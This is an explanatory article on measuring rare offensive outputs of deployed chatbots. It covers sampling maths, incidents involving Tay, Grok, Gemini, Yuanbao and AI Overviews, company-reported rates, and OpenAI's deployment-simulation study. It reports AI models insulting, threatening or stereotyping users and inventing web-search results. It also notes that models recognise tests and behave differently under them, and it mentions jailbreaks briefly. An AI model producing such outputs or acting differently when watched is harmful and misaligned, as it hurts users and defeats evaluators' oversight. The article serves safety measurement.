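# Rare offensive outputs of deployed language models and how they are measured

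## Why some offensive outputs appear only after millions of generations

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT use these models to answer requests from the public on almost any subject. Companies train the models not to insult, threaten or demean people. The training mostly works, but a model may answer politely several hundred thousand times and then produce a slur, or a crude generalisation about a nationality, in reply to a request that did not obviously provoke it.

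An output is a model's answer to one prompt, which is the text the model receives. An output counts as offensive if it is toxic (insulting, hateful or threatening) or stereotyped (treating people according to a generalisation about their group). The prevalence of offensive outputs is their share of all outputs in a stated stream of traffic, such as all of a chatbot's answers in a week.

Before release, developers typically test a model on hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models receive billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The paper gives two reasons why such a test can miss a failure. Users may write prompts unlike those in the test, and even if both sets of prompts come from the same distribution, the test may include too few to reveal a rare failure. Anthropic's summary of the paper, published under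 the same title, gives the example of a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training) that fails in thousands of test attempts and then works after perhaps a million attempts in use. The experiments concerned dangerous chemical instructions and power-seeking choices, not offensive language, but the same arithmetic applies to any behaviour that a detector (the classifier, judge model or human rater that labels each output) can mark as present or absent.

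### How a model draws an answer

Language models work on tokens, chunks of text that correspond very roughly to words. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes a model as a function from a string of words to a probability distribution over all possible next tokens. A separate sampling step picks one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then computes a new distribution from the longer text, and the process repeats until the answer ends.

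The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, write it in a form equivalent to this one, for an answer made of the tokens x₁ to xₘ:

P(answer | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × P(xₘ | prompt, x₁, …, xₘ₋₁)

One run through the loop is a draw, a single random sample from the model's distribution of answers to a fixed prompt. Two draws from the same prompt can differ from the first token onward, so the same prompt can produce both harmless and offensive answers. The per-prompt risk is the probability that one sampled answer is offensive. It equals the sum of the probabilities of all the offensive answers the model could give. Jones and colleagues call this the elicitation probability, and Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output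 Distributions*, call it query risk.

Small probabilities survive in this process because of how the model computes them. For each token i in its vocabulary the model produces a score zᵢ, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

Pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Language models typically turn scores into token probabilities with the softmax function, which uses exponentials, and the exponential of a finite number is always above zero. Every token therefore has some probability at every step, and every possible string has some probability as the answer to every prompt. Most strings are too unlikely to matter at any scale, but an insult in the middle of a heated conversation may be likely enough to appear over many generations.

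The T in the formula is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. At T = 1, the sampling step uses the model's distribution unchanged. Other values raise the ratio between any two token probabilities to the power 1/T. If an acceptable next word is 1,000 times as probable as an abusive one at T = 1, it is a million times as probable at T = 0.5 and about 32 times as probable at T = 2. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. A low temperature does not guarantee a clean answer, because under greedy decoding a prompt gets the same answer every time, and its per-prompt risk is 1 if that answer is offensive and 0 if it is not.

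Operators can also truncate the distribution. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the probabilities of the rest to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, say 90%, and discards the others. Both methods prevent the model from generating any answer that requires a discarded token, and abusive words are often improbable enough to be discarded.

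An answer can be improbable without containing any improbable token. If an answer has 20 tokens, each with a conditional probability of one half, no truncation rule in ordinary use would remove any of them, yet the whole answer has a probability of 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. Truncation can even make such an answer more likely. If top-p sampling keeps exactly 90% of the probability at each step, rescaling multiplies each token's probability by 1/0.9, which makes the whole answer about eight times as probable. A stereotype about a group, written in ordinary words and fluent grammar, fits this pattern better than a slur does.

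A measured risk applies to a model at particular sampling settings. Angell et al. and Dorman et al. both sampled at temperature 1.0, which is a sensible baseline, but a product that runs the same model at a lower temperature with truncation will produce offensive outputs at different rates.

### Why training leaves a remainder

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, which includes abuse and prejudice. In post-training, it learns to give answers that people judge to be good and to avoid certain kinds of answer. According to Dorman and colleagues, undesirable outputs are often frequent after pre-training, and post-training pushes them into the tail of the distribution, where outputs are rare and extreme. They argue that, at the scale of current use, outputs that are almost impossible to observe in testing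 will turn up with some regularity.

Part of the reason that the tail does not empty is mathematical. A common form of post-training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards the model for preferred answers and at the same time penalises it for moving too far from the distribution it started with. In the ideal case this objective has an exact solution:

P_new(answer) = P_old(answer) × exp(reward / β) / Z

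Here β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose that offensive answers to some prompt had a total probability of one in a thousand before training, and that each earns a reward 7β lower than an acceptable answer. Their odds fall by a factor of e⁷, about 1,100, to roughly one in a million. A larger reward gap would lower the odds further, but only an infinite gap would reduce them to zero. Real training only approximates this solution, and may do better or worse on a given prompt.

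Rare failures are also hard to train away because training produces few examples of them. Reinforcement learning corrects the answers it samples. Once offensive answers to ordinary prompts are down to one in a million, a training run that samples 100,000 such answers has about a 90% chance of containing no offensive ones. Testing misses them for the same reason. Developers respond by training on prompts that provoke failures more often, which helps to the extent that the improvement generalises to prompts nobody thought of.

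Many operators add a filter that blocks offensive outputs before they reach users. The rate at which users see offensive outputs is then the rate at which the model produces them multiplied by the filter's miss rate. If one in 10,000 of the model's outputs is offensive and the filter misses 1% of those, users see one offensive output for every million the model generates.

### Counting events with a small probability

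If each of n outputs has probability p of being offensive, the expected number of offensive outputs is np. Each output adds 1 to the count if it is offensive and 0 otherwise, so its expected contribution is p, and expected values add whether or not the outputs are independent.

The chance of seeing at least one needs independence. One output is clean with probability 1 − p, and all n are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one offensive output is

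1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − exp(−np)

with the approximation good for small p. The table gives both quantities for p = one in a million, a round number chosen for illustration.

| Outputs (n) | Expected offensive outputs (np) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 30 million | 30 | practically 100% |

If a model produces an average of one offensive output per million, a test of 1,000 outputs will find none about 99.9% of the time. With the same settings and kind of prompts, the model will produce about 30 offensive outputs in 30 million, give or take five or six.

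The row for one million is easy to miscalculate. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues use the same numbers, a million queries a day at a risk of one in a million, and equate the chance of at least one harmful output with np, which is 1. That approximation is accurate only when np is well below 1. The average is one harmful output a day, but about 37% of days would pass without any.

### What a clean test leaves open

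A tester who sees no offensive output in n trials can still put an upper bound on the true rate, p. The usual 95% upper bound is the largest p at which n trials would still have a 5% chance of producing no offensive output. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n. Since −ln(0.05) is 2.996, the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

If none of 1,000 test outputs is offensive, the 3/n upper bound on the rate of offensive outputs is 0.3%. The true rate may be far lower, but the result is compatible with three offensive outputs per thousand, which would mean 3 million a day for a model that produces a billion outputs daily. To lower the bound to one in a million, the tester needs about 3 million outputs with no offensive ones. The bound also assumes that the test outputs are a random sample of the traffic in question. If the tester wrote the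 prompts, it applies only to prompts of that sort.

A billion messages a day is a low figure for the largest chatbot. Chatterji and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, report that ChatGPT's consumer plans averaged 2,627 million messages a day in the week ending 26 June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier. In early August 2025, Newsio's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025) carried a company statement that daily messages had passed 3 billion. More recent announcements report numbers of users instead of messages. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), published in August, mentions more than 1 billion users, and IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese news report from November, quotes an OpenAI product head as saying there were 1.2 billion weekly users.

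Chatterji and colleagues counted 700 million users sending 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 each. If that average still held, 1.2 billion users would send roughly 4.4 billion messages a day. The average may well have changed. OpenAI found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start, which suggests a higher average, but the latest 200 million weekly users arrived within 60 days, and newcomers lower the average.

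If each message receives one answer and one answer in a million is offensive, there are about 2,600 offensive outputs a day based on the exact June 2025 message count, or about 4,400 based on the rough estimate. A test of 1,000 outputs that finds none offensive still leaves open a rate as high as 0.3%, which would mean nearly 8 million offensive outputs a day at the June 2025 count.

### How many outputs a measurement needs

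Seeing one offensive output shows that the risk exists. Measuring the prevalence takes more. If X is the number of offensive outputs among n independent ones, each output contributes a variance of p(1 − p), so X has variance np(1 − p). The natural estimate of the prevalence is X/n, whose standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the error relative to the quantity itself:

relative standard error = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

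The precision of a prevalence estimate depends almost entirely on the expected number of offensive outputs, np, where n is the number of outputs sampled and p is the prevalence. When offensive outputs are rare, the relative standard error is about 1/√(np), so an error of 20% requires np = 25. At a prevalence of one in a million, that means sampling 25 million outputs. Reducing the error to 10% requires 100 expected offensive outputs, or a sample of 100 million.

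Estimating a prevalence of one per million with a relative standard error of 20% takes about 25 million generations, and 20% is not a demanding standard. A tester who finds 25 offensive outputs in 25 million has a 95% interval of about 0.65 to 1.5 per million. If the developer then halves the prevalence, a second run of the same size would contain 12 or 13 offensive outputs on average. That difference is about two standard errors, which is barely enough to distinguish the improvement from chance.

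Offensive outputs are probably not independent, because a user who draws one hostile reply in a conversation may go on to draw several more. When offensive outputs cluster in this way, the true error is larger than the formula gives, because the formula assumes independence.

The obvious way to collect these numbers is direct sampling, in which the tester generates outputs from the unaltered model and counts the offensive ones. Whether this is practical depends on the tester. At an assumed 300 tokens per answer, 25 million outputs come to 7.5 billion tokens. Dorman and colleagues cite a figure from Google on the order of 10¹⁵ tokens processed per month. At that rate, the company's systems would generate the whole sample in about 20 seconds. The same sample is much harder to collect for an outside researcher who pays for each token or runs a model on a few rented processors. Both the company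 and the researcher also need a detector to label all 25 million outputs, and its false alarms can easily outnumber 25 real cases.

### Two models with the same prevalence

So far p has been a single number, as if every prompt carried the same risk. In general it is an average. Let q(x) be the share of traffic that consists of prompt x, and r(x) the per-prompt risk of x. Then

prevalence = Σₓ q(x) r(x)

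with the sum running over all the prompts that users send. Very different patterns of risk can give the same total.

One model might fail on every prompt with probability one in a million. Another might be perfectly safe on nearly all prompts but have a 50% chance of answering offensively on one in every 500,000 prompts it receives. Its overall rate of offensive outputs would also be one in a million (1/500,000 × 1/2). At a billion outputs a day, each model would produce about 1,000 offensive ones.

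Counting offensive outputs cannot distinguish the two models if the tester uses a new prompt for every output, because each output then has a one-in-a-million chance of being offensive in both cases. Reusing prompts makes the results differ. Suppose the tester picks 1,000 prompts at random and draws 1,000 answers to each. The first model, whose risk is the same on every prompt, will produce at least one offensive output with probability 63%, and rarely more than three. The second, which is offensive only on a few dangerous prompts, will almost always produce none, because the chance that the sample includes one of those prompts is only 0.2%. If it does include one, about 500 of the million outputs will be offensive. Both models average one offensive output per test over many tests, but a single test of the second is nearly worthless as an estimate of prevalence. To measure that model, the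 tester has to use new prompts instead of drawing repeated answers to the same ones.

The distinction also matters in practice. If a user reports an offensive answer from the first model, probably nobody will be able to reproduce it, and the developer will have no particular prompt to fix. With the second model, anyone who types the same prompt gets an offensive answer about half the time. The developer can find and fix the fault, but if the prompt spreads online and its share of traffic rises tenfold, the prevalence of offensive answers also rises tenfold, even though the model has not changed.

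Sampling settings also affect the two models differently. Greedy decoding would remove the risk from the first model as long as the most probable answer to each prompt is clean, which is likely when only one answer in a million is offensive. It might not reduce the second model's risk at all, because the most probable answer to a dangerous prompt could easily be offensive.

Real models presumably lie somewhere between these extremes, and experiments that draw thousands of answers to the same prompt can show where. For a given list of n prompts with unequal risks r₁ to rₙ and one answer to each, Jones and colleagues replace the formula for at least one event by a product over the individual prompts:

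1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₙ)

If one prompt has a 50% risk of producing an offensive output, the chance of getting at least one such output across all prompts is at least 50%, however safe the others are. The chance is about 63% with a million prompts that each have a one-in-a-million risk, even though no single prompt is dangerous.

Researchers can measure risks this small in four ways. They can generate answers to prompts that resemble real traffic and count the offensive ones, which measures prevalence directly but needs the sample sizes worked out above. They can search for adversarial prompts, which finds offensive outputs much faster but doesn't show how often ordinary users would see them. They can use rare-event sampling, which draws answers from an altered distribution where offensive ones are common, then reweights them to estimate the true probability. Or they can measure each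 prompt's risk of producing an offensive answer in a small test set, then extrapolate from the highest risks to the much larger number of prompts a deployed model will receive.

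## Offensive outputs from deployed systems and the rates their makers report

How often a deployed model gives offensive answers depends on the prompts users send as well as on the model, and a change in either can produce a scandal. Users who try to make a model misbehave increase the share of risky prompts. An operator who alters the system may raise the risk on many prompts at once. Sometimes neither has changed, and the model has happened to produce an answer that was always possible but unlikely. News coverage tends to treat all of these cases as the same kind of event.

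### Answers that users worked to provoke

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated the casual speech of young adults and learned from the people who wrote to it. Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours, after it had turned into what BBC's *Tay* called a Holocaust-denying racist. The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) reports that Tay posted some of the offensive tweets because users asked it to repeat their words, and generated others itself. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability.

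A program that repeats text on request will almost always produce abusive output when given abusive text, so a tester would find the fault on the first attempt. The tweets that users dictated to Tay are therefore not evidence of a rare failure. The tweets Tay composed itself are harder to interpret, because it was learning from hostile users while it wrote them.

The Hacker News reports that Microsoft deleted as many as 96,000 of Tay's tweets, but Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* gives more than 96,000 as the total number Tay posted. The figure is therefore better read as a count of all Tay's tweets than of the offensive ones.

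It is often hard for outsiders to tell whether a user provoked an offensive output. In March 2026, Reuters' *X investigating "racist and offensive" posts generated by Grok AI chatbot* (2026) reported that the social media platform X was investigating racist posts by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. The story came from Sky News, whose reporter said that Grok had written the posts "in response to user prompts". Reuters could not verify the accompanying video. Nearly everything a chatbot writes is a response to a user prompt, so the reporter's description does not show whether anybody asked for abuse.

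### A change that made offence common

Grok's better-known failure, in July 2025, had a different cause. The chatbot praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces xAI's explanation that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July added outdated instructions to the text that Grok received with each request. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

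xAI said that it traced the behaviour through ablations, experiments in which engineers remove parts of a system and see whether the fault persists. It blamed three passages. One described Grok as unafraid to offend politically correct people, another told it to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the last asked for engaging, humanlike replies. Together, on xAI's account, they led Grok to follow the earlier posts in a thread even when those contained hate speech, instead of declining to answer.

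Musk's explanation at the time had a slightly different emphasis. He wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The two accounts are compatible, since the new instructions would have raised the risk most in threads that were already hostile, and hostile users supplied such threads. But provocation cannot explain all of the outputs, because Engadget notes that some of the Nazi references appeared without any prompting. Although xAI published Grok's new instructions, outsiders have to take the company's word for the ablations because they cannot rerun the faulty version.

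An average over a long period can make such an episode look like a rare failure. Suppose one reply in 1,000 was offensive during the 16 hours and none were during the rest of July. With steady traffic, the monthly prevalence would be about one in 46,000. No test on 6 July, however large, would have found the fault, because it did not yet exist.

### Candidates for a rare draw

In November 2024 Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan, was using Google's chatbot Gemini for homework on the problems of ageing adults. Gemini replied with a paragraph addressed to "you and only you", which called him a burden on society and ended by asking him to die. Google told CBS News, which reported the case in *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, that language models "can sometimes respond with non-sensical responses", that this response violated its policies and that it had taken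 action to prevent similar outputs. In a further statement, quoted in Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'*, Google said that the response appeared to be "an isolated incident specific to this conversation".

Some Reddit users suspected that Reddy had manipulated the chatbot. He denied doing anything to provoke the message, and Google did not answer CBS News's questions about whether manipulation could produce such a reply.

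If Reddy's account is right, the message was unprovoked, but it was not necessarily improbable. A chatbot's prompt at each turn includes the conversation so far, so a long homework session is a prompt that perhaps nobody else has ever sent. One hostile answer to that prompt could occur whether its probability was one in a million or one in two. Estimating the probability would require restoring the conversation to the point just before the message and generating the next answer thousands of times.

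Outsiders ran a cruder test by continuing Reddy's conversation from a shared link. PPC Land's *Google's Gemini AI model generates harmful messages urging user self harm* collects posts from people who did this and received more hostile drafts. One of them claimed that such replies came "pretty often" if the user's message ended with a stray space. These are social media claims, and the people who continued the chat started from a text that already contained the death wish, which makes further hostility more likely. Still, the posts are some evidence that the original reply was not a single unlucky draw. Google said it was working to disable further sharing and continuation of the conversation, which would protect users but also prevent outsiders from repeating the test.

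Tens of millions of people use Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao each day inside the Chinese messaging app WeChat. In January 2026, a user who asked it for help with code received replies that included "Get lost" and called one request "dumb", according to The Star's *It's HAL out there* (2026). The user said the prompts contained nothing sensitive, and posted screenshots and a screen recording. Tencent apologised for "a low-probability anomaly of the model's output" and said its logs showed no sign that a human had written the replies.

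The user reported two insults within two hours, which would be very unlikely if every output carried the same tiny, independent risk. Suppose that each Yuanbao output had a one-in-a-million chance of being insulting and that a busy user sent 50 messages in two hours. The chance of exactly one insult would be about one in 20,000, and the chance of two about one in 800 million. For each such user who was insulted twice, about 40,000 would have been insulted once. The Star knew of no earlier reports of insults from Yuanbao. Many people never complain, but it is hard to believe that some 40,000 insulted users all stayed silent. Something in that conversation probably raised the risk well above its usual level.

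A second incident supports this reading. On the eve of the Chinese New Year in February, a man in Xi'an asked Yuanbao for a festive image and revised his request several times. Yuanbao returned an image with an obscenity about his mother in place of the greeting. TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026) reports that Tencent blamed abnormal outputs in multi-turn interactions. The users in both incidents had been asking for repeated changes. "Low probability" may fairly describe how seldom a conversation goes wrong in this way, but once one has, another insult may not be improbable.

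### A stereotype that anyone could reproduce

The largest case of 2026 involved AI Overviews, the generated answers that Google places above its search results. In August a Reddit user noticed that when people typed that they were alone with someone, AI Overviews responded very differently depending on the nationality named. In *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups* (2026), Tangermann and Christian repeated the searches. When they typed "I'm alone with an African", AI Overviews advised them to lock the door and call the emergency services if they felt unsafe. They found similar answers for people from numerous countries, including India.

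NDTV's *'Call Police If You're Alone With An Indian Man?'* describes a comparison by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. Searches about Indian, Colombian or South African men sometimes returned safety warnings, while those about German or British men returned reassurance. Answers about women were generally relaxed, whatever their nationality. The pattern had exceptions, and Diario Popular's *La IA de Google quedó bajo la lupa por respuestas* notes that a French search about being alone with a Haitian returned an answer saying nationality made no difference.

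Users could get a stereotype without asking for one. Unlike xAI, Google did not publicly attribute the failure to a faulty update. The failure was limited to a narrow group of similar prompts, but the risk on those prompts was high, so anyone who knew the phrase could reproduce the answer within minutes.

Bhaskar Mitra, who studies information retrieval, tried three versions of the query himself. In *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query* (2026), he reports a harmful answer for "muslim" and none for "christian" or "hindu". He adds that other users had seen harmful answers for other religions, and suggests that results vary with place, time and user, or because Google samples its answers. If Google does sample, three searches are too few to show a difference between religions. Even if all three had the same 50% chance of a harmful answer, a tester would get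 exactly Mitra's pattern one time in eight. Deutsche Welle's comparison covers more groups, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but a proper test would repeat each search many times from the same location.

On 20 August Google agreed that the results were not what they should be. It said that the answers depended on the search and that it had not designed them for any particular group. Diario Popular reports that by 26 August the same searches no longer reliably produced the same answers.

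### Why a screenshot has no denominator

A screenshot shows, at best, that a model produced one offensive output. It doesn't show how many outputs came before it or how many attempts the user made. People share the insult and leave out the polite answers around it. At ChatGPT's June 2025 traffic, a model with one offensive output per billion would still produce two or three a day, enough for a steady stream of screenshots, and it could look the same in the news as a model with a rate a thousand times higher.

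Even the count of offensive outputs, the numerator of the rate, may be wrong. After AI Overviews launched in the United States in May 2024, Google wrote in *AI Overviews* that a very large number of the circulating screenshots were fake, including some that appeared to show dangerous advice about smoking during pregnancy. Others were genuine, such as the answer to "How many rocks should I eat?", which relied on a satirical article. According to Google, practically nobody had searched for that question before the screenshots spread. After such publicity, people repeat the search to see the answer for themselves, which changes the traffic.

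Incident databases have the same gap. *Tencent Yuanbao AI Insults User Due to Model Malfunction* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classifies the January case as an AI incident because the insult harmed the user directly. Adding up such entries gives a count of known events, which depends on press attention as much as on how models behave.

### Meta's figures for BlenderBot 3

A company that runs a chatbot knows how many outputs it generates, so it can publish a rate. Meta did this for BlenderBot 3, which it opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. Users could give any message a thumbs-down and choose a reason. Meta AI's announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), reported that users flagged 0.16% of responses as rude or inappropriate. Within days the press had screenshots of the chatbot repeating stereotypes about Jews, including a claim that they were "overrepresented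 among America's super rich" (Fortune, 2022). Meta then added a note reporting that users had flagged 0.11% of 260,000 messages as inappropriate and that 25% of participants had given feedback.

A rate based on user flags misses inappropriate messages that nobody flags. Meta's researchers later measured this gap in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), which analysed 2.76 million messages that the chatbot wrote between 5 August and 17 November 2022. They report that users flagged 0.10% of the messages as inappropriate, although their count of 2,272 flagged messages works out at 0.08%. They also paid crowdworkers to judge a sample, with three people rating each message and the majority deciding. The crowdworkers judged 1.1% of the messages inappropriate, about 11 times the reported rate of user flags.

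If the sample was representative, about 30,000 of the 2.76 million messages (1.1%) were inappropriate. The crowdworkers also re-examined the 2,272 messages that users had flagged and rated 45.8% of them good, leaving about 1,230 that they considered bad for any reason. Users therefore flagged at most about 4% of the inappropriate messages.

Only 19% of conversations contained any reaction from the user, positive or negative. The people most likely to elicit abuse were also poor reporters of it, and those who were trying to elicit it had little reason to complain. Xu and colleagues classed conversations as adversarial if Meta's safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of the messages, a threshold they describe as relatively arbitrary. The crowdworkers found 2.4% of the chatbot's messages inappropriate in adversarial conversations and 0.59% in the rest, but the rates of user flags were almost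 equal, at 0.104% and 0.099%.

Adversarial conversations contained 29% of the chatbot's messages and, by a rough estimate from these rates, just over 60% of the inappropriate ones. The remaining inappropriate messages, more than 11,000 of them, came in conversations where users were behaving more or less normally. All the figures describe what remained after filtering, since the deployed system replaced any response that its classifier recognised as unsafe.

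Outsiders can check much of this because Meta released more than 353,000 conversations along with the users' feedback, according to ParlAI's project page, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. The release includes only chats from people who agreed to share them, and these people may have behaved better than those who declined.

### Google's figure for AI Overviews

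Google's 2024 post gives a far lower rate, with a content policy violation found on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries on which AI Overviews appeared. Google itself judged which answers were violations, and it counted any that were potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against its rules, a broader category than offensive language. It does not report how many queries it examined, over what period, or how it looked for violations, though the post mentions user feedback and external reports just before the figure. If Google relied mainly on those, the BlenderBot results suggest that the true rate could be many times higher.

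The Decoder restated the figure as one in 7 million searches, but the figure counts unique queries, so a query that a million people type counts only once. For example, people might type 7 million unique queries a total of 70 million times, with only one of those queries triggering a violation. The rate per unique query is then one in 7 million, however many people type that query. The rate per search is one in 70 million if one person types it, but one in 1,000 if it goes viral and 70,000 people type it.

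In practice, nobody outside Google can check the figure. To confirm it by sampling, an outsider would need about 21 million unique queries without a violation, by the rule of three, and would have to draw them from Google's own traffic.

| Published figure | Event | Judge | Traffic | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% (Meta AI) | Rude or inappropriate response | Users | Live demo, August 2022; number of messages not given | No |
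| 0.11% (Meta AI) | Inappropriate response | Users | 260,000 messages, August 2022 | In part, from the later release |
| 0.10% (Xu and colleagues) | Inappropriate response | Users | 2.76 million messages, August to November 2022 | Yes |
| 1.1% (Xu and colleagues) | Inappropriate response | Paid crowdworkers | Sample of the same messages | Yes |
| Under 1 in 7 million (Google) | Policy violation | Google | Unique queries showing AI Overviews, 2024 | No |

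The table's rates for AI Overviews and BlenderBot 3 are in different units, and people looking up facts behave differently from people testing a chatbot for fun. The table therefore doesn't show that AI Overviews were tens of thousands of times safer than BlenderBot 3.

System cards, the technical documents that developers publish with new models, usually report how often a model answers acceptably on a set of test prompts. Developers choose these prompts, often because they are difficult, so multiplying the failure rate by daily traffic would not give the actual number of offensive outputs. OpenAI's deployment simulation replays past user conversations through an unreleased model in an attempt to get closer to real use.

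### Small rates and large counts

Companies under criticism generally point to the rate. Google argued in its post that with billions of queries a day there are bound to be some oddities and errors, and Tencent made the same point without a number when it used the phrase "low-probability anomaly". Critics look at who received the output and what it contained. A rate counts a brusque "Get lost" the same as the message Gemini sent to Sumedha Reddy's brother. Reddy, who was sitting next to him when it arrived, told CBS News that it could have put someone who was alone and considering self-harm "over the edge".

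The companies have a good reason to report rates instead of counts. A count rises with popularity even if the model improves, so it is a poor way to compare systems. BlenderBot 3 produced 30,000 or so inappropriate messages, about 290 a day. A chatbot with ChatGPT's June 2025 traffic and a hypothetical prevalence of one in a million would produce about 2,600 a day, nine times as many, although each of its answers would be 11,000 times less likely to offend. The second model would be the better choice, but it would insult more people, and its lower rate would not make the insults less hurtful to them.

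A low overall rate is much less reassuring when the offensive outputs concern particular groups. If searches about being alone with a person of some named nationality made up one in 10 million unique queries, every one of them could return a racist warning and the overall rate would still be below Google's one in 7 million. A rate averaged over all queries is therefore almost no evidence about how the system treats Somalis or Muslims.

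For that, the company would have to report the rate among queries that mention each group, and compare the groups. The comparison is essential because advice to call the police if you feel unsafe looks unobjectionable unless you know that the same search about a Norwegian returns tips on starting a conversation. OpenAI's study of names and stereotypes in ChatGPT compares answers this way, but a user who sees only one of the two answers may have no reason to flag it.

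## Counting offensive outputs in realistic traffic

The main argument for counting offensive outputs in realistic traffic is that only a representative sample shows how often users will meet them. A developer who writes test prompts can measure how risky those prompts are but has to guess how often users will send them. A random sample of real conversations avoids this guess because it already contains each kind of prompt in roughly the right proportion.

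Such a sample can also include prompts that testers are unlikely to think of. Few people checking a search engine for racism would have typed that they were alone with an African, but some users did. Real conversations also include long sessions of repeated corrections, like those in which Tencent's Yuanbao became abusive. A fault like Grok's in July 2025 would be easy to find this way. If the faulty instructions made one reply in 1,000 offensive, replaying 10,000 recent threads with those instructions would have produced about ten offensive replies before any user saw one.

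An unreleased model has no traffic to sample, so OpenAI's deployment simulation uses traffic from the model already in service. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this method on several versions of ChatGPT in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The researchers first draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They cut off each conversation right after the drawn message and call what remains the prefix. If a user asked for a cover letter, asked for a shorter version and then complained about the tone, the prefix might end with the complaint.

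The candidate model then writes the next answer in an environment built to resemble the real product. In the paper's notation, X → Y is the resulting set of answers for a candidate X and an older model Y. The share of answers that show a behaviour c, r_c(X → Y), is the forecast of r_c(X), the rate at which X will show that behaviour once X is deployed.

An automated audit first searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued yet, and the researchers add what it finds to their list. They then settle on a detector for each behaviour on the list, here a prompt for another language model, and count the answers each detector flags.

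If OpenAI releases the model, the researchers run the same detectors on its real conversations. They check whether the list missed an important kind of misbehaviour, whether each rate rose or fell as forecast, and how close the forecast came to the actual rate. Most safety tests don't include this step because they produce no forecast.

Each replay includes only one answer from the new model, and the older model wrote all the earlier ones. If the new model tends to stay hostile after one hostile reply, as Yuanbao apparently did, the replay will miss the later insults. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments. That is reassuring about average rates, but a rare tendency to stay hostile could matter a good deal to the users who encounter it while barely changing the average.

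Another advantage of replays over conventional tests is that models seldom recognise them as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into real use and tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of the conventional test material as tests. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which accompanied the paper. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, but it can also behave worse. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models prone to reasoning about their graders that respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

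### The conversations in the study

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All were the "Thinking" versions, which reason at length before they answer. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, and the other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a web search. They used GPT-5 Thinking to check only the last answer in each conversation for all 20 categories.

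The sample covered only people who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It excluded Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding tool Codex, conversations with attached files, and the API, through which other companies build products on OpenAI's models.

Some of these exclusions probably affect the measured rate of offensive language. People who want abusive material have a reason to use temporary chats or opt out of data sharing, and products built on the API may give the model a sarcastic persona or different sampling settings. The true rate across all of OpenAI's services could therefore be higher than the study's. It could also be lower, since business customers presumably send more routine prompts.

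### Rates of hate and harassment

Two of the 20 categories, hate and harassment, are close to offensive language. Hate covers abusive, demeaning or violent content about protected classes, such as ethnic or religious groups. Harassment covers abuse, hostility and threats against any other person or group. The table gives the rates per 100,000 answers, from the paper's appendices.

| Model | Hate, forecast | Hate, after release | Harassment, forecast | Harassment, after release |
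|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | none | 11.4 | none | 32.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.2 | 38.0 | 38.6 | 70.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.6 | 17.8 | 29.2 | 56.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |

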